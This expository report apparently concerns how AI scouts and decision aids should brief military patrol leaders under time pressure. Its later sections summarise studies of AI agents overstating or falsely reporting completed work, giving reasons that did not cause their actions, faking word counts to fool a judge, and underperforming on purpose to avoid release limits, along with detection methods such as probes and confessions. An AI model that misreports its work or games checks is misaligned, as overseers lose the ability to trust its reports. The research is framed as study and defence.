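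With no time limit, people took about 30 seconds for each review. When they were given 30 seconds, they used only about 20. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but they did hardly any better.

### How much explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles on explanations from AI. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to an AI's advice raised performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of the people who had only the advice, where 50% would mean no effect. Compared with no help, advice and explanation together raised performance by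 0.52 standard deviations, which puts the average person with both ahead of about 70% of the people with no help, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or the removal of many participants from the analysis. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, which was not quite significant either.

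The type of explanation made no significant difference. Showing which inputs had influenced the AI gave a gain of 0.11, showing similar examples gave 0.07, and showing what would have changed the AI's answer gave −0.02, but differences this size could easily be due to chance. A designer therefore can't expect to fix an unhelpful explanation just by switching to another type. Haag suggests that whether the explanation suits the task matters more.

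Haag did not analyse decision time, so these figures do not show whether explanations are less useful when people are in a hurry. But explanations usually helped only a little, so not much would be lost if hurry removed the benefit.

The RoboLeader experiment looks much more favourable, because a short reason improved performance and reduced over-reliance. Both results can be right if a reason's value depends on whether the person can check it. Someone can weigh "Dense fog in the area" against what else they know, whereas a highlighted word in a hotel review proves very little. In the alien puzzles, the stated symptom let people check the recommendation against a couple of rules instead of all of them.

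A reason probably helps someone in a hurry only if they can check it faster than they could work out the answer themselves. A leader can check "Returning to track" by glancing at the robot, but can't check "Object matches mine profile" unless a picture comes with it.

### Cadets, ambulance crews and ship's officers

Trained people may behave differently from volunteers recruited online. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task like the one the Patriot crews faced. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same experiment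 in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that military education can help people calibrate their trust in machines.

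That would support putting the effort into training, but the result may have other causes. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, so they had less reason to change their minds. They responded sensibly to the "extensively tested" label, but the researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, so that adviser was no more accurate than the other. Although the experiment did not include explanations, it does suggest that a few words about reliability can influence trained people within seconds, which makes it important that those words are true.

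Time pressure can also lead people to reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Summaries of earlier research also differ on how time pressure affects reliance on AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, cites studies in which people followed an AI less blindly when they had enough time to consider its advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less.

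These findings are consistent with each other if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer they already have. Someone who sees the advice first tends to accept it, while someone who has already answered tends to keep their answer. On this reading, a leader who has followed the robot safely all morning is likely to follow it into the trees, and one who decided an hour ago that it was faulty is likely to ignore a real mine warning. A display that guards only against over-reliance would make ignoring a real warning more likely.

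*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on four experienced ship's officers, who had to accept or reject manoeuvres proposed by collision-avoidance software in a simulator. The explanations compared each manoeuvre with an alternative, such as slowing down. They were highly valuable in encounters with several vessels, but could also increase the officers' workload. Four people are too few to establish much, but if the pattern is real, it is a problem for designers, because people most want explanations when they have the least attention to spare.

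### How far the results carry over to combat

None of these experiments combined soldiers, explanations and a limit of a few seconds. The hurried puzzle-solvers took about 41 seconds for each alien and the hurried reviewers about 20 seconds for each review, while a patrol leader may have only five seconds. The participants risked losing at most a small bonus, and they sat at a screen with one task.

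Some of the differences favour the soldier. A trained leader knows the robot and the ground, and can often check a report by looking, which no one could do with a hotel review. But Paleja and colleagues found that expertise does not guarantee that explanations will help.

Other differences suggest that over-reliance could be worse in the field. The AI in the experiments gave flawed advice 40% or 50% of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An army would not deploy a scout robot that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A leader whose robot has been right many times in a row may therefore be less likely to catch its next mistake.

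People in a hurry probably also copy more of a machine's mistakes on the battlefield when they see its answer first. The size of the effect is probably different there, and an army could measure it cheaply by adding timed decisions and deliberate robot errors to an ordinary field exercise.

### When to speak

When time is short, the best remedy is to send the message earlier. Jose and colleagues' software does this by simulating the ship's course ahead of time. In the simulation, it moves the ship and the other vessels forward five seconds, plans again, and repeats this until the ship would first leave its planned course. It then explains that manoeuvre before the real ship gets there.

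A scout robot could do the same. If its camera detects disturbed soil 20 metres ahead and it is moving at 3 km/h, it has 24 seconds before it reaches the spot. It could announce the turn straight away, giving the leader time to look at the picture. This doesn't help when the robot detects the hazard late or has lost its position without detecting the fault.

Asking leaders to commit to their own answer first would reduce how often they copy the robot's mistakes, but few patrols can spare another 14 seconds. A robot might get part of the benefit by giving its observation before its recommendation, such as "disturbed soil on track" before "go right", so that the leader has a moment to form a view. None of these experiments tested that order.

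The hotel-review results are also a reason to be careful with countdowns, because a timer on the leader's screen might cause the same rushing that left a third of the available time unused.

### How many words fit

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, recommend explanations of two to three seconds when people are busy or short of time. They did not test this figure, which is part of a conceptual framework, but they list trials in simulated emergencies as future work.

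At about 150 words a minute, a speaker can say five words in two seconds and seven or eight in three. Hsu and colleagues assume a slightly faster rate, 0.3 seconds a word, which allows six to ten words in the same two to three seconds.

The table applies the slower rate to messages from the scout robot. The two longest messages come from the example given earlier for the Army's transparency model. The last column shows how far a patrol moving at 3 km/h would walk while its leader listened to each message.

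| Message | Words | Seconds | Metres walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Possible mine." | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "Possible mine, checkpoint three." | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| "Leaving track. Possible mine, checkpoint three." | 6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| The robot's actions and reasons in full | 24 | 9.6 | 8 |
| Actions, reasons and predictions in full | 41 | 16.4 | 14 |

If the robot were 100 metres ahead, the leader could listen to all 41 words and still have 86 metres left before the turn, but if it were only 10 metres ahead, the patrol would reach the turn before the message ended. How much a robot can usefully say therefore depends on its distance from the patrol, which the robot can usually estimate.

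Even a two-second message may be too long when people are already moving. Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, studied teams practising resuscitation on a manikin with a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies. In a pilot with 19 people, the cart told them where to find things with phrases such as "Kindly open drawer 1". At 150 words a minute, that takes only 1.6 seconds, but people rummaged through the drawers while they waited for it to finish. The researchers shortened the phrase to "Drawer 1".

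The original phrase was within Fernando and colleagues' limit, but its only useful words came at the end. A robot should say the most important word first, so that a leader who stops listening after one second has still heard "mine".

One way to shorten an explanation is to give only the most important part. Jose and colleagues' software scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up penalties, such as those for collision risk and departure from the planned speed. To explain its choice, it mentions only the penalty that the chosen manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative.

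Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying on the track scores 40 for mine risk, 6 for exposure to the enemy and 0 for delay, a total of 46. Going through the trees scores 5, 2 and 4, a total of 11. Leaving the track cuts 35 points for mine risk and 4 for exposure but adds 4 for delay, so the robot would report only the mine.

This method keeps reports short, but it can select only points in favour of the robot's choice, so a leader would never hear about the delay. Because there is evidence that reasons can persuade people to accept mistakes, the robot should use any words it has left for the main drawback. "Possible mine. Trees not checked." takes two seconds and gives both the reason and the drawback.

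### Voice, screen or vibration

In their main experiment, Tanjim and colleagues compared ways of delivering the cart's messages. Eighty-four people took part across 26 sessions, and 39 of them had some clinical background, mostly less than six months. Each team did three five-minute drills. In one, the cart spoke to help people find supplies and flashed its lights to remind them to give medication. In another, it used lights for supplies and speech for medication. In the third, it gave no signals.

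Participants rated the version with spoken directions and flashing reminders as the least work, the most useful and the easiest to use. The reverse arrangement came second, ahead of the silent cart. The researchers reported only these ratings, not whether the teams worked faster or made fewer mistakes. A person operated the cart from behind it, so its timing was probably better than a real robot's would be. The cart also never explained its instructions.

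Speech can reach people wherever they are looking, whereas a team can miss a light if nobody is near it. But speech is hard to hear in noisy places, and too many spoken alerts could add to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms. Participants in the pilot also struggled with plain alert sounds from the cart, because they could not tell what they were supposed to do.

Fernando and colleagues likewise recommend speech for people whose hands and eyes are busy, and text for quieter moments. They favour combining channels, such as a spoken alert with a picture. For a patrol leader, that would mean a few words in an earpiece, with the camera picture and map position on a screen. The position belongs on the screen because reading out an eight-digit grid reference digit by digit takes over three seconds. At night, though, a lit screen could give the leader away.

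Neither group tested vibration. A buzz on the wrist is silent and leaves the eyes and ears free, which makes it attractive for a patrol close to the enemy. It can carry only a few meanings, and people's trouble with alert sounds suggests that soldiers would need to practise even those. It would probably work best as a signal to halt or listen, followed by speech. It could not give a reason unless the leader had learned a code for it.

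### Detail on request and under load

Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, or only in the kinds of situation that call for them. This suits a leader who has time to ask a second question. The robot reports "possible mine", and the leader can press a button to see the picture, which sensor detected the object, or the alternatives the software rejected.

This arrangement is weak because a leader has to suspect a problem before asking about it. Someone who accepts "possible mine" without question will never press the button, and the people most prone to over-relying on the robot are probably the least likely to ask. The robot therefore has to give any warning that would change the decision, such as "position uncertain", without being asked, and keep only supporting detail for requests.

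Matschak and colleagues propose telling users that the final decision remains theirs, which could counter the tendency to hand responsibility to the AI. But their example, "Final decision authority remains with you", would take 2.4 seconds to speak in full and use up most of the time available for the warning itself. A commander can give this reminder before the patrol instead.

Fernando and colleagues also propose that the machine adjust its explanations to the user's state. Sensors would measure brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and software would use these to estimate workload, stress and mood. A stressed operator would hear "Clear path detected. High certainty." and get a fuller explanation once the stress eased.

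Shortening messages under load makes sense, but the framework is also meant to increase the user's trust. When the AI performs badly, the framework calls for corrective or reassuring explanations to win that trust back. This could be dangerous on a patrol. If the robot has just mistaken two shadows for mines, the leader is right to trust it less, and a confident message might undo that judgement when the patrol most needs it.

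A manual switch between short warnings alone and warnings with reasons would be simpler than reading a leader's heart rate. The leader could change the setting when the patrol leaves cover or comes under fire, and would always know whether the robot gave no reason because it had none or because the switch was set to short warnings.

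## Whether the report matches what the machine did

A robot's message can be short, well timed and relevant to the leader's decision, and still be false. A faithful report accurately states what the machine did and what caused it to do so. A scout robot might report that it searched a stretch of track that it skipped, or it might describe its action correctly but give a plausible reason that was not the cause.

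A misreported action is easier to catch than a false reason, because someone can compare the message with a record of the robot's movements. A false reason may not contradict anything in that record. Suppose the scout leaves the track near checkpoint 3 and reports, "Tripwire. Going round." The wire is real, but the software turned the scout because the ground under the trees was smoother, and would have done so without the wire.

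The patrol may come to no harm that morning, but the leader now believes that the robot steers round tripwires. If the next wire lies across the smoothest ground, the robot may drive straight on, and a leader watching its course will think the way is clear.

### Why a fluent reason need not be the real one

Some software can easily report its real reason. The ship-steering software in Jose and colleagues' study chose a manoeuvre by adding up penalties and took its explanation from the same penalties. But a neural network turns a camera image into a movement through a huge number of numerical operations, none of them labelled "tripwire" or anything similar. If it also writes a sentence, it produces one word after another, according to what its training has made likely.

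That training usually scores the sentence against examples of good explanations and the movement against examples of good driving. It does not compare the sentence with the calculation behind the movement, because nobody has that calculation in readable form. Suppose every wire in the training examples lay on rough ground. The network could learn to turn away from rough ground and, separately, to write "tripwire" whenever a wire was in view. Both outputs would score perfectly, and the fault would show only when a wire lay on smooth ground.

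Writing the reason before acting doesn't solve this. The network can then use its own sentence as an input, but it still has the camera image and may choose the action from that alone. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained on images alone, with no instructions, succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% with instructions. The instructions added little because the test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image was usually enough to identify the task. A robot like this could repeat its orders perfectly in a back brief and then make almost no use of them.

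### False work reports by software agents

The best measurements of false reports come from software agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on a computer and then write a message about what they did. These agents aren't weapons and don't move anything, but investigators can check their messages against a complete record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that an agent writes its own plan and final report, while the surrounding software logs its actions. Neither the plan nor the report can influence the log, so the log is a fair test of both.

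*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except one that refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every model could hold all the files for a job in its working memory at once, so none had to skip any. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had seen at least one line found only in that file.

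Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It admitted the gap in only about one in five.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but readers of their reports knew that someone still had to look. Similarly, if a robot has searched only half a track, "half the track searched" is a much safer message for a patrol leader than "track clear", even though it is a worse result.

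More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes this, because a grader who sees only the final message may score a confident claim above an honest admission. They did not test this explanation. They deliberately made the jobs large and tangled because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore a rate for demanding reviews, not for software agents in general.

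*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) draws on records of programmers working with agents on real projects. The researchers collected claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and sorted 339 of these into four kinds. The table adds an invented equivalent of each kind for the scout robot. The shares total more than 100% because some claims fit more than one kind.

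| Kind of false claim | Share | What the scout might report |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Track clear", after searching only the left side |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "Two vehicles", when its camera recorded three |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | "Turned for tripwire", with nothing to show that the wire caused the turn |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Bridge intact", from a picture of another bridge |

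Yang and colleagues then checked a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Many of the false claims appeared alongside real work. One agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy after a real health check, but the check had examined the previous version. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what the test covered and what remains unchecked. The scout would then report, "Left side searched. Right side not searched."

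Unsupported causes made up 25 of the 339 claims, or 7.4%. False reasons could still be common, because the 339 include only claims that a user noticed and challenged. Users tend to discover unfinished work eventually, but they may never discover that a reason was wrong. In Mittal, Neville and colleagues' *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 experienced users rated failures of software agents, and they rated the more severe failures as harder to notice.

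None of these percentages applies to a battlefield robot, because a coding agent writes freely about hours of work, while a scout might send four words from a fixed list, triggered directly by its sensors. But if Smyth and colleagues are right about the cause, any machine whose reports come from a language model could have the same fault if its training rewarded reports for looking good. That could include a robot that summarizes its own patrol, or a debriefing tool such as ARCADE. A patrol leader also doesn't have the time that Yang's programmers had to put things right. Resolving a challenged claim took the programmers an average of 4.3 further messages and the agents nearly 13 minutes.

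### Robots that state their reasoning

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn images and written instructions into movement, and some write out their reasoning first. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examine whether models that drive cars act on the reasoning they state. They call reasoning useful if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, so reasoning can be useful without being faithful.

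A human annotator compared the reasoning that a model called Alpamayo gave for 200 driving scenes before and after a round of training that rewarded better driving. After the training, the model often planned a more accurate path even where its reasoning was no better or was worse, so the written reasoning did not always reflect what had improved the driving.

To measure consistency, they next split each decision into a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and a planned path, and had an AI judge check five links between these and the camera image. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the link. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only to plan accurate paths passed all five checks in 43% of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61% but made the paths slightly less accurate. For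 a human partner, the most important link is between the stated justification and the planned path, which held in 59% of cases without the extra reward and 71% with it.

The models did much worse with rare dangers. The researchers edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency planned a suitable path in 32% of them and gave suitable reasoning in 18%, but its reasoning and path both responded to the hazard in only five scenes (7.6%). Alpamayo's did so in about three (4.6%). A difference of two scenes is weak evidence of which model is better. In one scene with an added cyclist, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

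That contradiction is at least visible. But a model could also write "slowing for the cyclist" and slow down, even though it was reacting to the brake lights of the car in front, and its explanation would pass every consistency check. Foutter and colleagues accept this, and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Comparing a robot's words with its movements can therefore expose some false reasons, but cannot confirm that a reason is true.

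### Building the report from the log

The most direct remedy is to generate the report from recorded data instead of letting a model write it freely. In *Skeptic*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried this with a language model that writes and revises programs for a simulated robot arm. In one run without their system, the gripper closed in front of a drawer handle without gripping it. The control software returned only that the closing command had finished, and the model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. It then gave up on a second task because that task involved the same drawer.

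Their system builds an event log for the model to work from. It first records the robot's own readings, such as how far the jaws closed, then adds the depth camera's measurements, and finally draws a conclusion. It labels every line as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference. After a failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the log recorded that the jaws had closed to 4 mm, that there was no surface between them, and that the nearest surface was 2.6 cm further on. It listed "empty close" as an inference.

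The average number of tasks the model wrongly judged impossible fell from 19.5 out of 60 to 8.5. Some of the improvement may have come from a second change, a stricter rule on which lessons the model could save and reuse. The labels are still worth copying, because they let a reader question the conclusion without rejecting the measurement.

A log repeats any error the machine's sensors make, such as a false position. It also may not show what caused an action. The scout's log might show that the detector flagged a wire and that the wheels turned two seconds later, and a reader would naturally assume that the detection caused the turn. The log can show whether it did only if the engineers designed the software so that every turn passes through a recorded decision, such as a list of penalties.

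Calling text a "log" also makes it seem more authoritative. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges assessed a robot from camera frames and were swayed by an accompanying line of text that claimed the robot was making progress or losing ground. People also accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with a clear reason. Each line of a log should therefore come from an instrument, and a model's summary of events should never be labeled a log.

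### Training a separate honest account

When a model has to write freely, its developers can train it to give a second account whose only purpose is honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. The model first answers a request as usual, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The model is then prompted for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

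OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations that it did not confess would be higher.

One task called for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool a weak judge. In its confession, it then reported that the counts were wrong.

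Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that fools the judge of its answers would not simply fool the judge of its confessions too. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of getting a fake solution past the judge, so faking has the higher expected reward. If the model then denies faking in its confession, the denial might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily verify that, so an honest confession should succeed more than half the time and earn more reward. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

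For a scout, this kind of confession would suit questions about actions, such as whether it had searched the whole stretch, but it looks weaker on reasons. Barak and colleagues tested whether an outside monitor could detect that a hint or bias had influenced a model's answer, and in many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. Another test checked for deliberate underperformance by telling the model that it would not be released if it scored above 50%. Training seemed to make confessions worse on this test. In most of the failures, the model reported that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explicitly state that it had done so to stay below the limit.

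Confessions also failed most often when the model was confused. A robot that has accepted a false position could report honestly and still confess to nothing. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

### Reading the network's internal activity

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, looked for signs of a false report in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They ran three fairly small open models, of 8 to 14 billion parameters, through tasks in which the tools either worked normally or failed, for instance because a file was missing. They recorded the activations at each step. Human annotators judged that the final report falsely implied success in 940 of 3,210 runs.

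The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict that judgement from the activations at the first step, the most recent steps and the final report. The probe calculates a risk score at every step of the agent's work. If the score passes a set level, the system tells the agent to review its work and correct any claim that the evidence does not support. The system runs the same check on the final report.

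Given one false report and one faithful one, the probe scored the false one as riskier 91–93% of the time, depending on the model. When a prompt pressed one of the models to complete its task and not give up, 80.9% of its runs ended in a false report of completion. MCAIR's corrections cut this to 19.7%. Replacing the pressure with a request to report failures honestly cut it to 33.1% without any probe, and combining the request with MCAIR cut it to 9.8%. Anyone using such a model should try the request for honesty first, because it only requires changing the prompt.

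To use a probe, an army would need access to the network's activations, which the seller of a closed model may not provide, and many labelled runs from tasks like the ones the robot performs. A probe of this kind detects only that a claim of completion is probably false. It would not show a patrol leader which part of the track the robot had missed or why it had turned into the trees.

### Reporting progress and uncertainty with each action

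A robot can also report a few numbers about its state that engineers can check against events. *LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot model that produces three signals with every action. The first estimates how close the task is to success. The second predicts the movements up to the next milestone, such as closing the gripper on a part. The third estimates how far off the current motor command might be. The model learned from more than 20,000 hours of real robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts.

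The signals worked fairly well on recordings that the researchers had not used for training. Estimated progress had an average correlation of 0.91 with actual progress, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The estimate also fell when the robot made a mistake, such as abandoning an object it was supposed to pick up, so it did not simply track elapsed time. At a setting that raised a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, a sudden rise in uncertainty came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure, which is enough time to say about four words.

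With these signals, a patrol leader could answer several questions without needing a verbal explanation. If the scout's predicted movements led to the wrong gap in the trees, the leader would know the robot had chosen the wrong target. If they led to the right gap and the robot veered off anyway, the fault would more likely be in its steering.

It is less certain whether the signals are faithful. Lou and colleagues describe them as part of the control process, because the model can use its progress estimate and predicted milestone to select an action. But for four of the seven tasks on real robots, they chose a version in which the predicted milestone was not used to select the action. In those tasks, the robot could in principle have displayed one milestone while working toward another. The researchers list tests of faithfulness as future work.

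### How an intervention test works

An intervention test changes one possible cause, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the action changes. If the scout turned because of the tripwire, it should not turn when the wire is gone. Engineers could run this test in a simulator by removing the wire or the smooth ground from the scene. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the scout turned in 100 runs of each version of the scene.

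| | Smoother ground under the trees | Ground equally rough everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Wire on the track | 97 | 6 |
| No wire | 96 | 4 |

Removing the wire makes almost no difference to how often the robot turns, but removing the smoother ground nearly stops the turns, so "tripwire" was not the reason. The engineers need all four versions because a robot might turn for either cause. If they removed only the wire, such a robot would still turn, and they would wrongly conclude that it ignores wires. They would find the mistake when it also turned in the version with a wire and no smoother ground.

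If a robot writes out its reasoning, researchers can edit that text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes a few sentences of reasoning before each short burst of movement. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts at 10 tasks for each combination.

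| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot had the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions, and only the reasoning differed. Correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with improvement on all 10 tasks. The text was therefore helping to steer the arm, since changing it would have made no difference if the model had already decided what to do from the image.

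The stated reasoning was only part of the cause, however. The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. With a correct instruction and the wrong reasoning, the robot still succeeded about three-quarters of the time, so it was often acting on something other than what it had written. In three other sets of tasks, where the goal depended less on the wording, wrong reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. The same robot's stated reasons can therefore affect its actions a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another, so testers would have to repeat the test for each kind of terrain and task.

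If a robot writes no reasoning, checking what drove its action requires intervening inside the network. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes copying activations from one run into another and seeing which of two places the robot then reaches for. If the copied activations redirect the arm, they carry information that decides the target. A probe provides weaker evidence because it can show that information is present in the network but not that the network uses it.

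A patrol leader cannot run any of these tests in the woods and has to rely on tests done beforehand. A sensible rule would let the robot give a cause only if that cause has passed an intervention test in similar conditions. If "tripwire" has not passed, the robot should report the turn and the wire as separate facts and add "cause of turn unknown". After the patrol, engineers could test whether the wire caused that particular turn by replaying the robot's recorded sensor data through the same version of its software with the wire edited out.

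## What a useful report contains, line by line

A scout robot that has just left the track could report dozens of things, from its battery level to the slope of the ground, but only some help a patrol leader make a decision. The table lists eight that do, along with the decision each one informs and when the robot can leave it out.

| Item | Decision it serves | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
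| Who is reporting, and when it saw this | Which robot to look for, and whether the news is still fresh | There is one robot and it is reporting live |
| What it did, compared with its orders | Whether to override it | It is doing what the leader expects |
| What it saw, kept apart from what it inferred | Whether to accept the inference or check it | The leader has no time to check, and the picture is on the screen |
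| The one reason that decided its action | Whether the patrol should react to the same thing | The leader would do the same whatever the reason |
| How sure it is | Whether to act on the inference | Every plausible figure leads to the same choice |
| What it means for the people | Whether to halt, carry on or go another way | Training has already fixed the response |
| What it needs, by when, and what it will do without an answer | Whether to reply now or later | It needs nothing, or standing orders cover it |
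| Its own faults and limits | How far to rely on the rest of the message | The fault could not change the decision |

Long military practice supports the first three, which the Army's spot report and SITREP together cover. But the Army wrote these formats for human senders, and nobody seems to have run a controlled test of them with robots.

Experiments support including the deciding reason and the level of certainty. A short reason helped people in the RoboLeader experiment, and Rovira's coloured reliability marks helped people whose task was demanding. Both were very small additions to a display. In Haag's pooled results, explanations added little on average, which is another argument for keeping the reason to a phrase.

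The other three items are supported mostly by argument. The item on what the news means for the people resembles the predicted outcomes in the SAT model, but the IMPACT experiment did not test predictions separately. The case for stating a deadline and a default comes from situations like the fictional casualty evacuation, where the order left out what the robot should do if its radio failed. The case for admitting limits is a little stronger, because when software agents admitted that their review was incomplete, their readers at least knew that someone still had to look.

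Engineers in other fields ask for much the same things. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) draws on 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers in fields such as aviation, space and manufacturing. The requirements include regular status updates, alerts when a robot fails, and a decision aid that explains its suggestions and notifies the person when it lacks the data to make one. Designers widely want these items, but a requirement is not evidence that the item improves anyone's decisions.

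### The scout's message in full, and in eight words

Suppose the scout has detected a possible tripwire near checkpoint 3. By the earlier figures, about one such alert in three is a real wire, and the leader should halt whenever the chance of a real wire is above one in ten. A message with all eight items might look like this.

| Item | The scout's words |
|---|---|
| Who and when | "Scout One, now." |
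| Action against orders | "Left track before checkpoint three, against orders." |
| What it saw | "Saw thin line across track, ankle height." |
| What it inferred, and how sure it is | "Tripwire, one in three." |
| Deciding reason | "Turned to avoid line." |
| Meaning for the patrol | "Halt. Don't follow: trees not searched." |
| Need, deadline and default | "Check picture within two minutes. No answer, Scout One waits." |
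| Limits | "Position last confirmed at checkpoint two." |

"Turned to avoid line" assumes that this cause has passed an intervention test. If it has not, the robot can report "cause of turn unknown", which is just as short. The report's last line gives the most recent place where something other than the robot's own software confirmed its position, to guard against an undetected position error.

The message is 47 words long and takes about 19 seconds to speak. A patrol moving at 3 km/h walks 16 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable if the robot is 100 metres ahead, but at ten metres it makes the message useless, so most of these lines belong on a screen.

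By contrast, a robot could truthfully report "Rerouting, all systems normal" whether it was going around a tripwire, avoiding a fallen tree, or following a false position that its software had accepted. The leader can't use this report to choose between halting and walking on, so it has no value under the value-of-information rule. It could even do harm, because "normal" sounds like an all-clear.

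A robot can also fail by reporting too much:

"Scout One reports a route change between checkpoints three and four. Battery is at seventy-one percent and all motors are within limits. Forward sensors detected a linear object, length one point eight metres, height eleven centimetres. Terrain cost is nine point four on the left and three point one on the right. The object is classified as a possible tripwire, confidence zero point three two one four."

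Everything in the report may be accurate, but "tripwire" is the 58th word. The leader hears it after 23 seconds, having walked 19 metres towards the wire. The report also omits the fact that the robot has not searched the trees.

When the leader has only a few seconds, the robot could cut its message to eight words, which take 3.2 seconds to say: "Tripwire ahead, one in three. Halt. Trees unsearched." A leader who stops listening after the first second has heard "tripwire ahead" and will probably treat the tripwire as certain. That mistake is safe on a track where a one-in-ten chance of a tripwire is enough to justify a halt.

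The most serious loss is the observation. Without it, the leader has to look at the picture to learn that the robot saw only a thin line, which could be a vine. Losing the position line matters too, because "ahead" is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position, though this is a small problem if the leader can see the robot.

The short message also omits the reason for the robot's turn, and the leader will almost certainly assume it was the wire. If the robot turned for another reason, the patrol will still be right to halt, but the leader will expect the robot to avoid the next wire too. The debrief has to correct that expectation. Leaving out the deadline and the default does the least harm, because the leader can settle both before the patrol sets off.

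### Why "possible" and "likely" mislead

The scout's warning should give the probability of a tripwire. Shortening it to "possible tripwire" would save two words, but the leader couldn't tell whether the chance was 2%, when the patrol should walk on, or 60%.

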